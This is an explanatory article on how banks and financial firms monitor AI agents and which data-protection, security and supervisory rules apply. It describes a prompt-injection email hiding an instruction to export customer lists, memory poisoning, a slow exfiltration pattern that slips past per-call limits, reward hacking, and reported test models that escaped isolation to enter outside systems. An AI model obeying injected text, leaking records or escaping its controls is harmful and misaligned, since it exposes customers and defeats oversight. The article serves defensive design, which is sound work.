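# Monitoring what AI agents do in banks and financial firms, and the rules that require it

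## What AI agents do in financial firms and what monitoring them means

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans a task and carries it out by calling software tools, with limited human direction. Banks, insurers and payment firms use agents to sort customer mail, check payment instructions, review suspected fraud and write code. An agent with access to a customer database or a payment system can act on its own wrong answer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, so firms have to monitor their agents. Monitoring means checking and recording what an agent does with its tools, looking through the record for signs of misuse, and keeping a way to stop the agent. Data-protection law and guidance from financial supervisors (the public authorities that oversee financial firms) shape how firms do this.

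Some harmful actions are easy to recognise, such as a large payment to an unknown account. A bulk export of customer data is harder to recognise. It moves many customers' records out of the system that holds them, in one call or many small ones, and each step can look like ordinary work.

### One task, call by call

A tool is a program or database that the agent may use, such as a customer search. A tool call is one request to that program or database, with parameters such as the customer, the amount of money or the address. The language model generates a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the parameters. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result as text, so the model never accesses the database directly. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes the resulting loop,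 in which the system receives a goal, splits it into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach.

A hypothetical bank's customer-service agent has four tools: search customers, export a report, send email, and issue a refund. A customer writes that the bank charged her twice for a replacement card. The agent receives her message together with the bank's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model generates a plan to find the customer, confirm the double charge, refund one charge, and write back. It then calls the customer search with her account number as the parameter. The database returns her name, contact details, and recent transactions, including two £10 charges on the same day. The surrounding software adds this result to the model's input. The model now has the evidence it needs for its next call, a £10 refund to that account. After the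 refund goes through, the model makes a final call to send her an email.

That is three calls, and the bank can monitor them in two places. The first is a policy gateway, a checkpoint outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call. It might allow a £10 refund at once and hold a £2,000 refund until a member of staff has looked at it. Because the gateway is outside the model, its limits apply even if the model fails to follow an instruction forbidding large refunds. The second place is the audit log, which records which agent did what, for whom, with which data and with whose approval.

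People oversee AI agents in two ways. Under human approval (also called human-in-the-loop), a person reviews an action before it runs. Under human monitoring (human-on-the-loop), the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Neither method scales well. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The Board considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows, and suggests that in some cases a firm may need another AI system to help monitor them.

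### How harmless calls add up to a bulk export

Suppose the same agent searches for every customer whose mortgage comes up for renewal next quarter, exports the result as a 40,000-row report, and emails the report to an address outside the bank. Staff routinely request such searches and reports, and customer-service agents routinely email outside addresses, so a gateway that checks each call separately could reasonably allow all three. The harm comes from the combination, which sends the exported customer records to someone who is not a customer.

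The agent can also extract the records slowly, making 200 searches an hour, each for a single customer and indistinguishable from the search in the refund case. Running day and night, it collects 4,800 records a day and 48,000 in ten days. If it then writes the details of 50 customers into the body of each email, it can send all 48,000 records out of the bank in 960 emails. A rule that blocks exports of more than 1,000 rows doesn't stop this, because the agent never uses the export tool.

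To catch the slow version, the bank has to count how many customers the agent looks up across calls. It can then compare that count with the number of customers who wrote in. If an agent looks up 4,800 people on a day when 300 sent messages, its owners need to explain the difference. The raw total is a worse guide, because thousands of customers might write in with genuine complaints after a system failure.

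### Four causes of the same harmful call

Four quite different failures could each result in 40,000 records going to an outside address and leave much the same entry in the audit log. If the bank fixes the wrong one, the problem will probably recur.

The simplest cause is the agent's own error. For example, an employee might ask it to send the renewal list to "Dana in mortgages", and the agent picks a Dana who works for an outside broker. The Financial Stability Board traces such mistakes to unclear instructions, missing information, goals that do not match what the firm wanted, and reward hacking, where a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job. It adds that some of these errors may appear only after the agent goes into live use. Testing before launch can't catch those errors, which is a good part of the reason for monitoring.

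Sometimes, though, the agent does exactly what its user asked but has more access than the task needs. Suppose a clerk who may view only her own branch's customers asks for a customer list. The agent's credentials cover the whole bank, so it lists every customer, and she forwards the list to a contractor who was meant to receive only one branch's. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Excess access also increases the damage from every other cause. An agent that can open only the record of the customer who wrote in cannot send out 40,000 records.

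Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, which makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A customer-service agent is badly exposed because its job is to read messages from strangers. An email about a card fee might also contain a line, in white type on a white background, that instructs the agent to export the customer list and send it to a given address. The model receives both the bank's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which has authority. The Financial Stability Board uses the term somewhat more broadly, for any malicious manipulation of prompts that bypasses a model's safeguards. It also describes memory poisoning, a related but slower attack in which an attacker plants malicious data in the store of knowledge an agent draws on and so changes its behaviour over time.

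An intruder who copies the agent's access key can call the search and export tools directly, without using the model, and the log will attribute those calls to the agent. Unlike the agent's own calls, these have no customer message or model session behind them, but a bank can notice this only if its log links each call to the request that led to it.

These causes can of course combine. An injected instruction does most damage where somebody has also been careless about access.

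### How far agents have spread in finance

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms online between October 2025 and January 2026 and put active adoption of agentic AI at 52%. That total includes the 29% of respondents that were still piloting, while the other 23% had reached the stages that the survey calls scaling or transforming. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the results, describes the 52% as "already experimenting", which is more accurate than "adoption".

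The sample also calls for some caution. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs and 149 were traditional institutions, and 37% had fewer than 50 employees. Participation was voluntary and firms rated themselves, so those keen on AI were more likely to answer. The question about agents drew about 339 usable answers. Among the traditional institutions in that group, 23% had deployed agents, 24% were piloting them, and 53% had not begun a pilot. Among fintechs, 25% had deployed agents and 33% were piloting them, so their lead was mainly in pilots. For a bank, the relevant figure is that roughly one in four traditional institutions had agents beyond the pilot stage at the turn of the year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. That is close to the centre's own 23%, though NVIDIA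 is not a neutral source because it sells the hardware.

In these figures, a firm that has deployed one agent counts the same as a firm that has deployed a hundred. Boston Consulting Group studied what share of AI applications were agents at 26 banks. According to Börsianer's *Banken* (2026), the banks are anonymous and all are systemically important, either globally or in their own country. In 88% of them, agents made up no more than a tenth of all AI applications. This is consistent with the Cambridge finding that many firms have agents, because agents can still be a small part of what each firm does with AI.

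In most published examples, an agent prepares something and a person decides whether to approve it. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank where an agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. Fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, June 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report on two kinds of agent at the US bank BNY. One validates payment instructions. The other finds weaknesses in the bank's software, writes the repair and submits it to a manager for approval. Neither has broad access to company-wide information, although some of these "digital employees" have company logins.

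Two European cases more closely resemble the invented bank. *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*, an article on the Polish news site Infor.pl, reports that PKO Bank Polski launched an agent in August 2026 that reads customers' messages, sorts them by subject and proposes what to do next. The bank planned 30 more agents by the end of the year, some for complaints and for protecting customers' transactions. At Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, a group of cooperating agents supported staff on more than 10,600 suspected debit-card frauds in 90 days, and staff still made the final decisions. By the bank's own figures, the number of cases in which staff changed the agents' recommendation fell by 30%. The recommendations may have improved, or the reviewers may have got used to agreeing, and that figure alone is not enough to tell which.

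An agent that issues refunds and sends email without anyone checking each step therefore has more freedom than most of the agents that banks have publicly described. It is still a reasonable example to plan for, because so many firms are in the pilot stage.

### What US banks changed in 2026

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and exploited software flaws to enter outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said the tested models had fewer safeguards than its public products.

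*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had set up internal teams to study how the models escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. According to the report, all major US banks use agentic AI, and no bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind. The banks were already blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, but their attention to agents they had built themselves was new.

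The account of what the banks changed relies on one to four unnamed banking and industry sources for each claim, and it doesn't link any specific change to a named bank. It is good evidence of the direction in which banks are moving, but it only weakly indicates how many have made the changes. Three of the sources also said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed.

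The evidence is strongest for changes to what agents can access. Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what internal agents can reach and separating those agents from critical systems. Two said banks were tightening credentials, keeping test environments separate from daily operations, and adding agents to their existing identity and access programmes. With such limits, the customer-service agent would have a search tool that opens one customer's record at a time and perhaps no export tool.

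One source said that banks were also limiting how long an agent can keep working, and another said that they were capping how much work it can do. Such a cap would cut short the slow export, a ten-day run of small searches, even if nobody had recognised the pattern.

Banks are also moving passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its own actions. One source said that institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. These are roughly the contents of an audit log. Reuters also reports that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. In that case, the log would attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

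One source concluded from what happened in July that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a US bank supervisor), told Reuters that banks were putting much more weight on monitoring after deployment because agents can behave in ways that testing and validation did not reveal.

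Four sources said that banks were reviewing their kill switches, which halt an agent or cut its access at once, and ways to find any processes the agent had started before it stopped. Halting an agent that handles part of a bank's daily work leaves that work undone. One source said that banks were therefore testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

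## Which data-protection and security laws apply

Several of the controls that US banks tightened in 2026, such as narrower access and fuller records, already had a basis in law. Most of that law is older than AI agents and doesn't mention them. It regulates customer data and the systems that hold it, so it applies to an agent that can search a customer database. The rules a firm must follow depend on its type, where its customers live and, for one American rule, who receives the data. A large firm often has to follow several.

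### One federal act, two sets of rules

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on how US financial firms protect customer data. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other federal agencies to set standards for administrative, technical and physical safeguards, according to the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The agencies' rules have the same aims but differ in how detailed they are, so a bank and a mortgage broker that run the same agent have different duties.

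The FTC's version, known as the Safeguards Rule, covers financial firms that the Act doesn't assign to another regulator. *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, the current text in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists mortgage lenders and brokers, payday lenders, finance companies, money-transfer firms, debt collectors and tax preparers, among others. Many fintechs are in this group.

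The rule protects "customer information", which means any record containing non-public personal information about a customer. Even the fact that someone is a customer counts. So does a list of names and street addresses, if the firm used private account data to compile it. The 40,000-row report of mortgage renewals would therefore be customer information even if it gave no balances or account numbers.

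A firm under the Safeguards Rule must assess its risks, encrypt customer information, manage changes to its systems and test its safeguards. It must also limit authorized users to the customer information they need for their duties. The provision that matters most for monitoring requires controls "designed to monitor and log the activity of authorized users" and to detect when those users access customer information without authorization, misuse it or tamper with it. A firm that holds information on fewer than 5,000 consumers doesn't need a written risk assessment or an incident response plan, but it must still log the activity of authorized users.

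Banks follow interagency guidelines on information security. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* apply to state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR Part 364* (2023) applies the same standards to insured state banks that do not. National banks follow matching guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

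The guidelines are binding, despite their name. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2001) cited as their legal basis Gramm-Leach-Bliley and section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets the agencies set operating standards for insured banks. Every bank must have a written information security programme. It must also consider eight specific security measures, but need only adopt those it concludes are appropriate. The eight include access controls, dual control (two people must act before a sensitive step goes ahead), and monitoring for attacks on customer information systems or intrusions into them.

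The eight measures don't require a bank to log what authorized users do, so they leave out mistakes such as an agent sending the renewal list to the wrong Dana, which is neither an attack nor an intrusion. A bank's duty to watch for that mistake comes from more general requirements. It must identify foreseeable internal threats that could lead to the disclosure or misuse of customer information, design its programme to control them, and adjust the programme when its technology changes. The written rules therefore give a payday lender a more explicit duty to log its agent than a national bank has, though bank examiners can narrow that difference in practice.

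### Securities firms and firms with a New York licence

Regulation S-P, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended in 2024, covers brokers, dealers, investment companies, and registered investment advisers and transfer agents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures to safeguard customer information* requires each to have a programme "reasonably designed to detect, respond to, and recover from unauthorized access" to customer information or unauthorized use of it. Unauthorized use is the important part for agents because an agent may be allowed to open a record but not to email it to a stranger.

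Regulation S-P also gives firms a strong reason to keep detailed logs. After a breach, a firm generally has to notify each person whose sensitive information was accessed or used without authorization, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm is unlikely. If the firm can't tell whose records were involved, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information is in the affected system, except people whose records it can reasonably rule out. For example, if a broker's agent leaks the records of 48,000 of its two million customers, the broker may have to notify all two million unless it has a log that ties each search to a customer.

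New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, covers any firm that operates with a licence, charter or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services law. These are typically state-chartered banks, insurers and New York branches of foreign banks. The regulation generally does not cover national banks, because their charters are federal.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) limits users' access to what their jobs require and makes firms review that access at least once a year. It also requires risk-based controls "designed to monitor the activity of authorized users" and to detect their unauthorized access to non-public information. "Non-public information" is narrower than the FTC's "customer information", because a person's name usually counts only in combination with something like a Social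 Security number, an account number or a password. A list of names and addresses is therefore covered if it includes mortgage account numbers, but otherwise it might not be, unless its disclosure would materially harm the firm's business.

The duties also vary with a firm's size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, and some others with low revenue or few assets, are exempt from the monitoring duty but must still limit access. The largest firms, broadly those with more than 2,000 employees or over $1 billion in annual revenue, must also collect their logs and security alerts in one place and monitor privileged accounts, which can change security settings or other accounts.

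Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) reports that the last provisions took effect on 1 November 2025, including a duty to keep an inventory of information systems. The inventory must record details such as each system's owner, location and sensitivity. Agents belong in it because the regulation defines an information system to include electronic resources that a firm organises to process or share information. Every year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign either a certificate of material compliance or an admission that the firm did not materially comply. Leaving an agent out of the inventory could therefore affect which of the two they can sign.

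All these US rules extend to suppliers with access to protected customer data. If a bank's agent includes customer records in its prompts to another company's model, that company will normally be a service provider whose safeguards the bank has to check.

### Whether an AI agent is an "authorized user"

The monitoring duties in the Safeguards Rule and the New York regulation apply to authorized users, so it matters whether an AI agent is one. The Safeguards Rule defines the term as "any employee, contractor, agent, customer, or other person" with authority to access the firm's systems or data. New York's definition is similar but leaves out customers and requires the person to take part in the firm's business operations.

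The word "agent" in these definitions is misleading, because in law an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an insurance agent. The phrase "or other person" also suggests that everyone on the list is a person. New York defines a person as an individual or an entity, such as a company or a partnership, and software is neither. The New York regulation also distinguishes "authorized user" accounts from service accounts, which programs normally use.

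On the plainest reading, then, an AI agent is not an authorized user, but that doesn't excuse a firm from monitoring it. The Safeguards Rule allows only authorized users to access customer information, so the agent's access has to count as the access of an authorized user, such as the employee who gave it the task. The firm must then log what that employee does through the agent. If there is no such person, the rule doesn't permit the agent's access.

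Neither definition mentions software, and this conclusion is an interpretation of the wording rather than a ruling by a court or regulator. But other duties have much the same effect. For instance, New York firms must detect any misuse or attempted misuse of an information system, whether or not an authorized user is responsible. The safest course is to treat the agent as an authorized user and to record the person it is acting for.

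### What "bulk" means in US law

Under all of the rules above, the basic duty to protect data applies to one customer's record as much as to 40,000. Only a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR 202, gives "bulk" a precise legal meaning. That rule is meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from hostile governments. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a page by the University of Colorado's CU Anschutz campus, gives its effective date as 8 April 2025 and lists six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

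*Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the thresholds for bulk data. Personal financial data becomes bulk when it concerns more than 10,000 US persons. For identifiers, such as a name linked to a Social Security number, the threshold is 100,000. If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest of their thresholds applies to the whole set. Encrypted or anonymised data still counts towards the threshold.

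The count adds together all covered transactions between the same US firm and the same recipient over the preceding 12 months, so splitting a transfer into small pieces doesn't avoid the rule. In the invented bank's slow export, each email carried the details of 50 customers. If the customers were American and every email went to the same recipient, the first 200 emails would include 10,000 people's details and the 201st would cross the threshold.

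The recipient also has to be the government of a country of concern or a "covered person". Covered persons include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by such companies or governments, and foreign individuals who mainly live in those countries or work for one of these companies or governments. For example, a software supplier in Ireland is a covered person if a Chinese company owns half of it, but a Chinese citizen living in the United States is not unless the Attorney General designates them individually. A firm can't tell any of this from an email address, so it has to check recipients before it lets an agent send them anything.

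Finally, the rule covers only certain kinds of dealings between the two sides. It prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions*, a firm may give a covered person access through a vendor, employment or investment agreement only if the firm meets specified security requirements. Both restrictions apply to firms that act knowingly, which includes firms that should have known.

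The Justice Department's rule would rarely apply to a bank that loses its mortgage list to prompt injection, because the bank has not sold the data or hired the person who stole it, though the theft would be a problem under the other laws. The rule matters more for an agent that routinely sends customer records to a supplier, because each call adds to the total. It can apply even if the supplier's staff never look at the records, since "access" includes the ability to read them.

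Section 202.505 of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts data transactions from the main restrictions if they are "ordinarily incident to and part of the provision of financial services". For example, a US bank can send payment details to a bank in China to complete a customer's transfer. The rule's examples also exempt a bank's use of a data centre in a country of concern to handle payments to that country, but not its use of the same data centre for payments within the United States. A bank would find it hard to argue that sorting domestic customers' complaints on a covered person's model was an ordinary part of providing financial services.

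### The GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU, whatever their industry. It also applies to firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It protects any information about an identifiable person, with no minimum number of records.

Article 5 sets out the basic principles. A firm must collect data for a specific purpose, use no more than that purpose requires, keep it secure, and be able to show that it has done so. An agent can break these rules without sending data outside the firm. If a customer asks about one card fee and the agent retrieves her full profile, including her mortgage and salary, it has processed more data than it needed.

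Article 25 requires a firm to build these limits into its systems and make them the default. For the customer-service agent, that could mean a search tool that returns only a name, contact details and recent card transactions. Instructing the model to ignore the rest of the profile would be a weak substitute, because the model would already have received the data.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires firms to match their security to the risk and test it regularly. It doesn't expressly require a log of every access, but a firm without one would struggle to demonstrate that its controls work. The log is also subject to the GDPR, since it contains data about customers and staff. Recording a customer's reference number is usually better than copying the whole record into the log.

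A firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the firm describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Article 35 specifically mentions new technologies, and an agent that can search a bank's whole customer base and send email will usually be a strong candidate for an assessment.

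Article 28 governs companies that process data on the firm's behalf, such as the host of a model. The firm needs a contract that, among other things, requires the host to process the data only on the firm's documented instructions and to get permission before using subcontractors. A host that used customers' messages to train models for its own purposes would exceed that role and become responsible for the processing in its own right.

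Separate rules apply when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A firm can transfer data to a destination that the European Commission has decided protects it adequately. For other destinations, the firm normally needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, with narrow exceptions for particular situations. A single tool call can be a transfer if it sends personal data to another company's servers outside the EEA. Because an agent chooses its tools as it works, the firm has to decide in advance which destinations the agent can reach.

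### DORA and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to most kinds of regulated financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment firms and crypto-asset service providers. Some small firms follow a simpler version of the rules.

DORA is more specific than the GDPR about system monitoring. Article 9 requires firms to limit access to data and systems to what legitimate and approved functions need. Article 10 requires mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with several layers of control and defined alert thresholds. Firms must also devote enough resources to monitoring user activity. DORA doesn't define a user as a person, so its wording fits program-operated accounts better than the American definitions do. Binding technical standards under DORA explicitly require least privilege, and require firms to be able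 to identify which user did what in their systems.

A firm covered by DORA should therefore be able to detect a large number of ordinary searches. The regulation sets no threshold, so the firm has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

Firms remain fully responsible under DORA when they rely on an outside technology supplier. They must keep a register of these arrangements, and their contracts must include terms such as where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data and how the firm can end the arrangement. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

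The EU's AI Act is the only law here that specifically regulates AI, and its strictest duties apply to a short list of "high-risk" uses. Two are specific to finance: assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. The list expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. It also includes some uses found in any industry, such as screening job applicants.

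A high-risk system must record events automatically while it runs (Article 12). Its design must let people understand and override its output and stop the system (Article 14). A firm that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, must monitor how it works, and must keep the logs it controls (Article 26). Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

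These duties were originally due in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit and insurance, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The example bank's customer-service agent is not high-risk while it answers questions and refunds card fees. If the bank later let it decide who qualifies for an overdraft, the agent could become high-risk even if the underlying model stayed the same. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR or DORA, which already apply to the agent.

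### Where UK law differs

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Articles 5, 25, 28, 32 and 35 remain close to the EU version. The clearest difference is in the rules on international transfers. The UK decides for itself which countries protect data well enough, and it has its own standard contract for transfers elsewhere. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also introduced a test of whether protection in the destination is "not materially lower" than in the UK.

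DORA and the AI Act are not part of UK law. A UK bank's duties to limit access and detect misuse come from the UK GDPR and from its financial supervisors' binding rules, including those on operational resilience. But a British group's subsidiary with a banking licence in Ireland must follow DORA, and the AI Act can apply to a British firm if people in the EU use its AI system's output.

### Card data

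The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a standard, not a law, published by a council that the large card networks founded. Firms that store, process or transmit card data generally have to follow it under their contracts with the networks or with the banks that process their card payments.

PCI DSS explicitly applies least privilege to accounts that applications and systems use, as well as to people's accounts. This means a firm doesn't have to work out whether its agent is a "person" before restricting the agent's account. PCI DSS also requires logs of access to cardholder data and automated review of those logs.

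Firms can also breach PCI DSS by accident. If the customer-service agent opens a disputed payment and sees the full card number, the standard may cover the agent, the model's host and the audit log. PCI DSS requires firms to make stored card numbers unreadable, so a log that copies the agent's input word for word could breach it. It is simpler to mask the number before the model receives it.

### From duties to controls

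None of these laws requires a policy gateway by name, and most let the firm choose its controls. The table uses the invented bank's customer-service agent to show one reasonable set of controls for meeting the duties. Each law applies only to the firms and data described above.

| Duty | Main sources | Control | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know which systems handle customer data | New York regulation; DORA | An inventory entry for every agent | The entry names an owner and lists the agent's tools and the data they can reach |
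| Assess risks before they cause harm | Safeguards Rule; Interagency Guidelines; GDPR Article 35 | A written assessment before launch and after major changes | The bank considers both the 40,000-row export and the slow version |
| Limit access to what the task needs | Safeguards Rule; New York regulation; GDPR Articles 5 and 25; DORA; PCI DSS | Least privilege | The search opens only the record of the customer who wrote in, and the agent has no export tool |
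| Monitor and log users | Safeguards Rule; New York regulation; DORA; PCI DSS | A separate account for the agent and an audit log | The log links each search to the message that led to it |
| Detect unauthorized use | Regulation S-P; Safeguards Rule; New York regulation; DORA | Alerts based on counts across many calls | An alert goes out when the agent looks up far more customers than have written in |
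| Consider dual control | Interagency Guidelines | Human approval for sensitive actions | If staff do need the agent to export a report, a second person must release it |
| Control where data goes | GDPR transfer rules; Justice Department rule | A list of approved recipients and a 12-month count for each recipient that is a covered person | The gateway allows email only to the address already on the customer's file |
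| Oversee suppliers | All the US rules on safeguarding customer data; GDPR Article 28; DORA | Checks on the supplier, contract terms and limits on what it receives | The model's host gets the disputed transactions, without full card numbers |
| Test the safeguards | Safeguards Rule; Interagency Guidelines; GDPR Article 32 | Regular tests with invented records | A tester hides an export instruction in an email and checks that the gateway blocks the result |
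| Log and oversee high-risk AI, from December 2027 | AI Act | Automatic event logs and trained staff who can stop the system | Nothing extra unless the bank lets the agent assess customers' credit |

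## What financial supervisors expect

Data-protection and security laws require banks to limit access and detect misuse, but they include little detail on how to do that with an AI agent. Financial supervisors try to fill in that detail with guidance. In 2026 several of them published guidance that covers agents directly, though almost none of it is binding.

### What guidance can and cannot compel

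A supervisor can penalise a bank for breaking a law or binding rule, or for running itself unsafely, but not normally for ignoring guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wrote this limit into its regulations in 2021. Guidance doesn't have the force of law under those regulations, and examiners (the officials who inspect banks) may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it. They may still refer to guidance for examples of sound conduct.

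Suppose an examiner learns that the invented bank's customer-service agent can export 40,000 customer records without anyone checking. Guidance may have led the examiner to ask about the export tool, but it gives no grounds for a penalty. The binding Interagency Guidelines on information security might provide them, because they require the bank to identify and control foreseeable threats to customer information.

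The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no direct power over any firm. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. It works through its members, the national authorities, which can adopt its ideas in their own rules and inspections. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes the FSB's practices as likely to influence supervisors in this way.

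### How agents fell outside the US model-risk guidance

For 15 years, US banks managed their mathematical models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It advised banks to have someone independent test each model, to understand the model's limits and to keep comparing its results with what happened. This approach suits a credit-scoring model, because the same figures produce the same score each time and the bank can check later which borrowers failed to repay.

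ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025) summarises a letter that the American Bankers Association sent to the White House in October 2025. The association argued that existing rules, such as the model-risk guidance, already covered nearly all the risks of AI. It also said that the guidance predated recent technology and that the agencies should update it after public comment.

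The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026 with a new version, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. At the same time, the OCC (2026) withdrew its handbook on model risk, its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

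The new model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the bulletin quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The bankers' letter had used model risk guidance as its main example of existing coverage, but less than six months later that guidance no longer applied to agents.

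The case for leaving agents out was reasonable. An agent can respond differently to the same message sent twice, and its supplier can change the underlying model in between. A correct result is also little evidence of how the agent reached it. The customer-service agent might open 200 other people's records before refunding the right customer, and it would still pass a test that checked only the refund.

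In December 2023, the OCC told banks that existing safety standards apply to AI even where guidance does not mention it, according to Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*. Banks therefore still had duties when using agents after the April 2026 exclusion, but they had little official advice on how to meet them.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework". According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. Despite its title, the bulletin concerns generative and agentic AI in ordinary banking work, not AI that surpasses human intelligence.

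The OCC's November framework covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It does not cover traditional models, so one application can come under two documents. If an agent handles overdraft requests by calling a conventional credit-scoring model, the April guidance applies to the scoring model and the November framework to the agent. Neither document covers agents at state-chartered banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, because the April guidance excludes agents and the OCC's framework does not apply to those banks.

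The OCC issued its framework on AI and autonomous agents for its own examiners. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new supervisory expectations. Banks don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk or decide separately how much AI risk they will accept. The OCC also tells examiners that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

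The OCC's AI framework uses permissive wording throughout. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes factors that examiners "may" consider and higher-risk uses that "may warrant" tighter limits. The framework's four risk tiers are illustrative and have no fixed controls attached.

Law firms nevertheless advise banks to read it closely. The advice is sensible, though the firms have an interest in selling it. A bank that knows which questions an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare answers, whether or not the OCC expects a formal self-assessment.

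The OCC divides the framework into six pillars. The middle column of the table follows the definitions in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and the last column applies them to the invented bank's agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent has authority to take | It may look up the customer who wrote in, refund card fees and reply |
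| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A mistaken refund costs £10, while a mistaken export exposes 40,000 people |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | The policy gateway blocks email to addresses that are not on a customer's file |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named employee receives its alerts and has authority to suspend it |
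| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues | Staff can answer the messages themselves if the bank halts the agent |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work, such as tests and independent review | The bank repeats its tests when the supplier changes the model |

The pillars contain 16 components, including data governance, privacy, cybersecurity, internal audit and performance monitoring. Most would be familiar to any bank's compliance department, but a few points are more specific to agents.

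An AI system can do harm while working perfectly in the technical sense. Ordinary IT monitoring checks whether a system is running, how quickly it responds and how many errors it produces. During the slow export described earlier, every customer search would succeed, so these measures would show nothing wrong. The OCC therefore suggests safeguards that depend on what the agent does, including rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when a measure of its activity gets too high.

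The OCC also doubts that testing an agent once is enough. Steptoe explains that an agent's behaviour can change when the bank edits its instructions or a supplier modifies the model. After such a change, earlier test results are weak evidence of how the agent behaves, even if its permissions have stayed the same.

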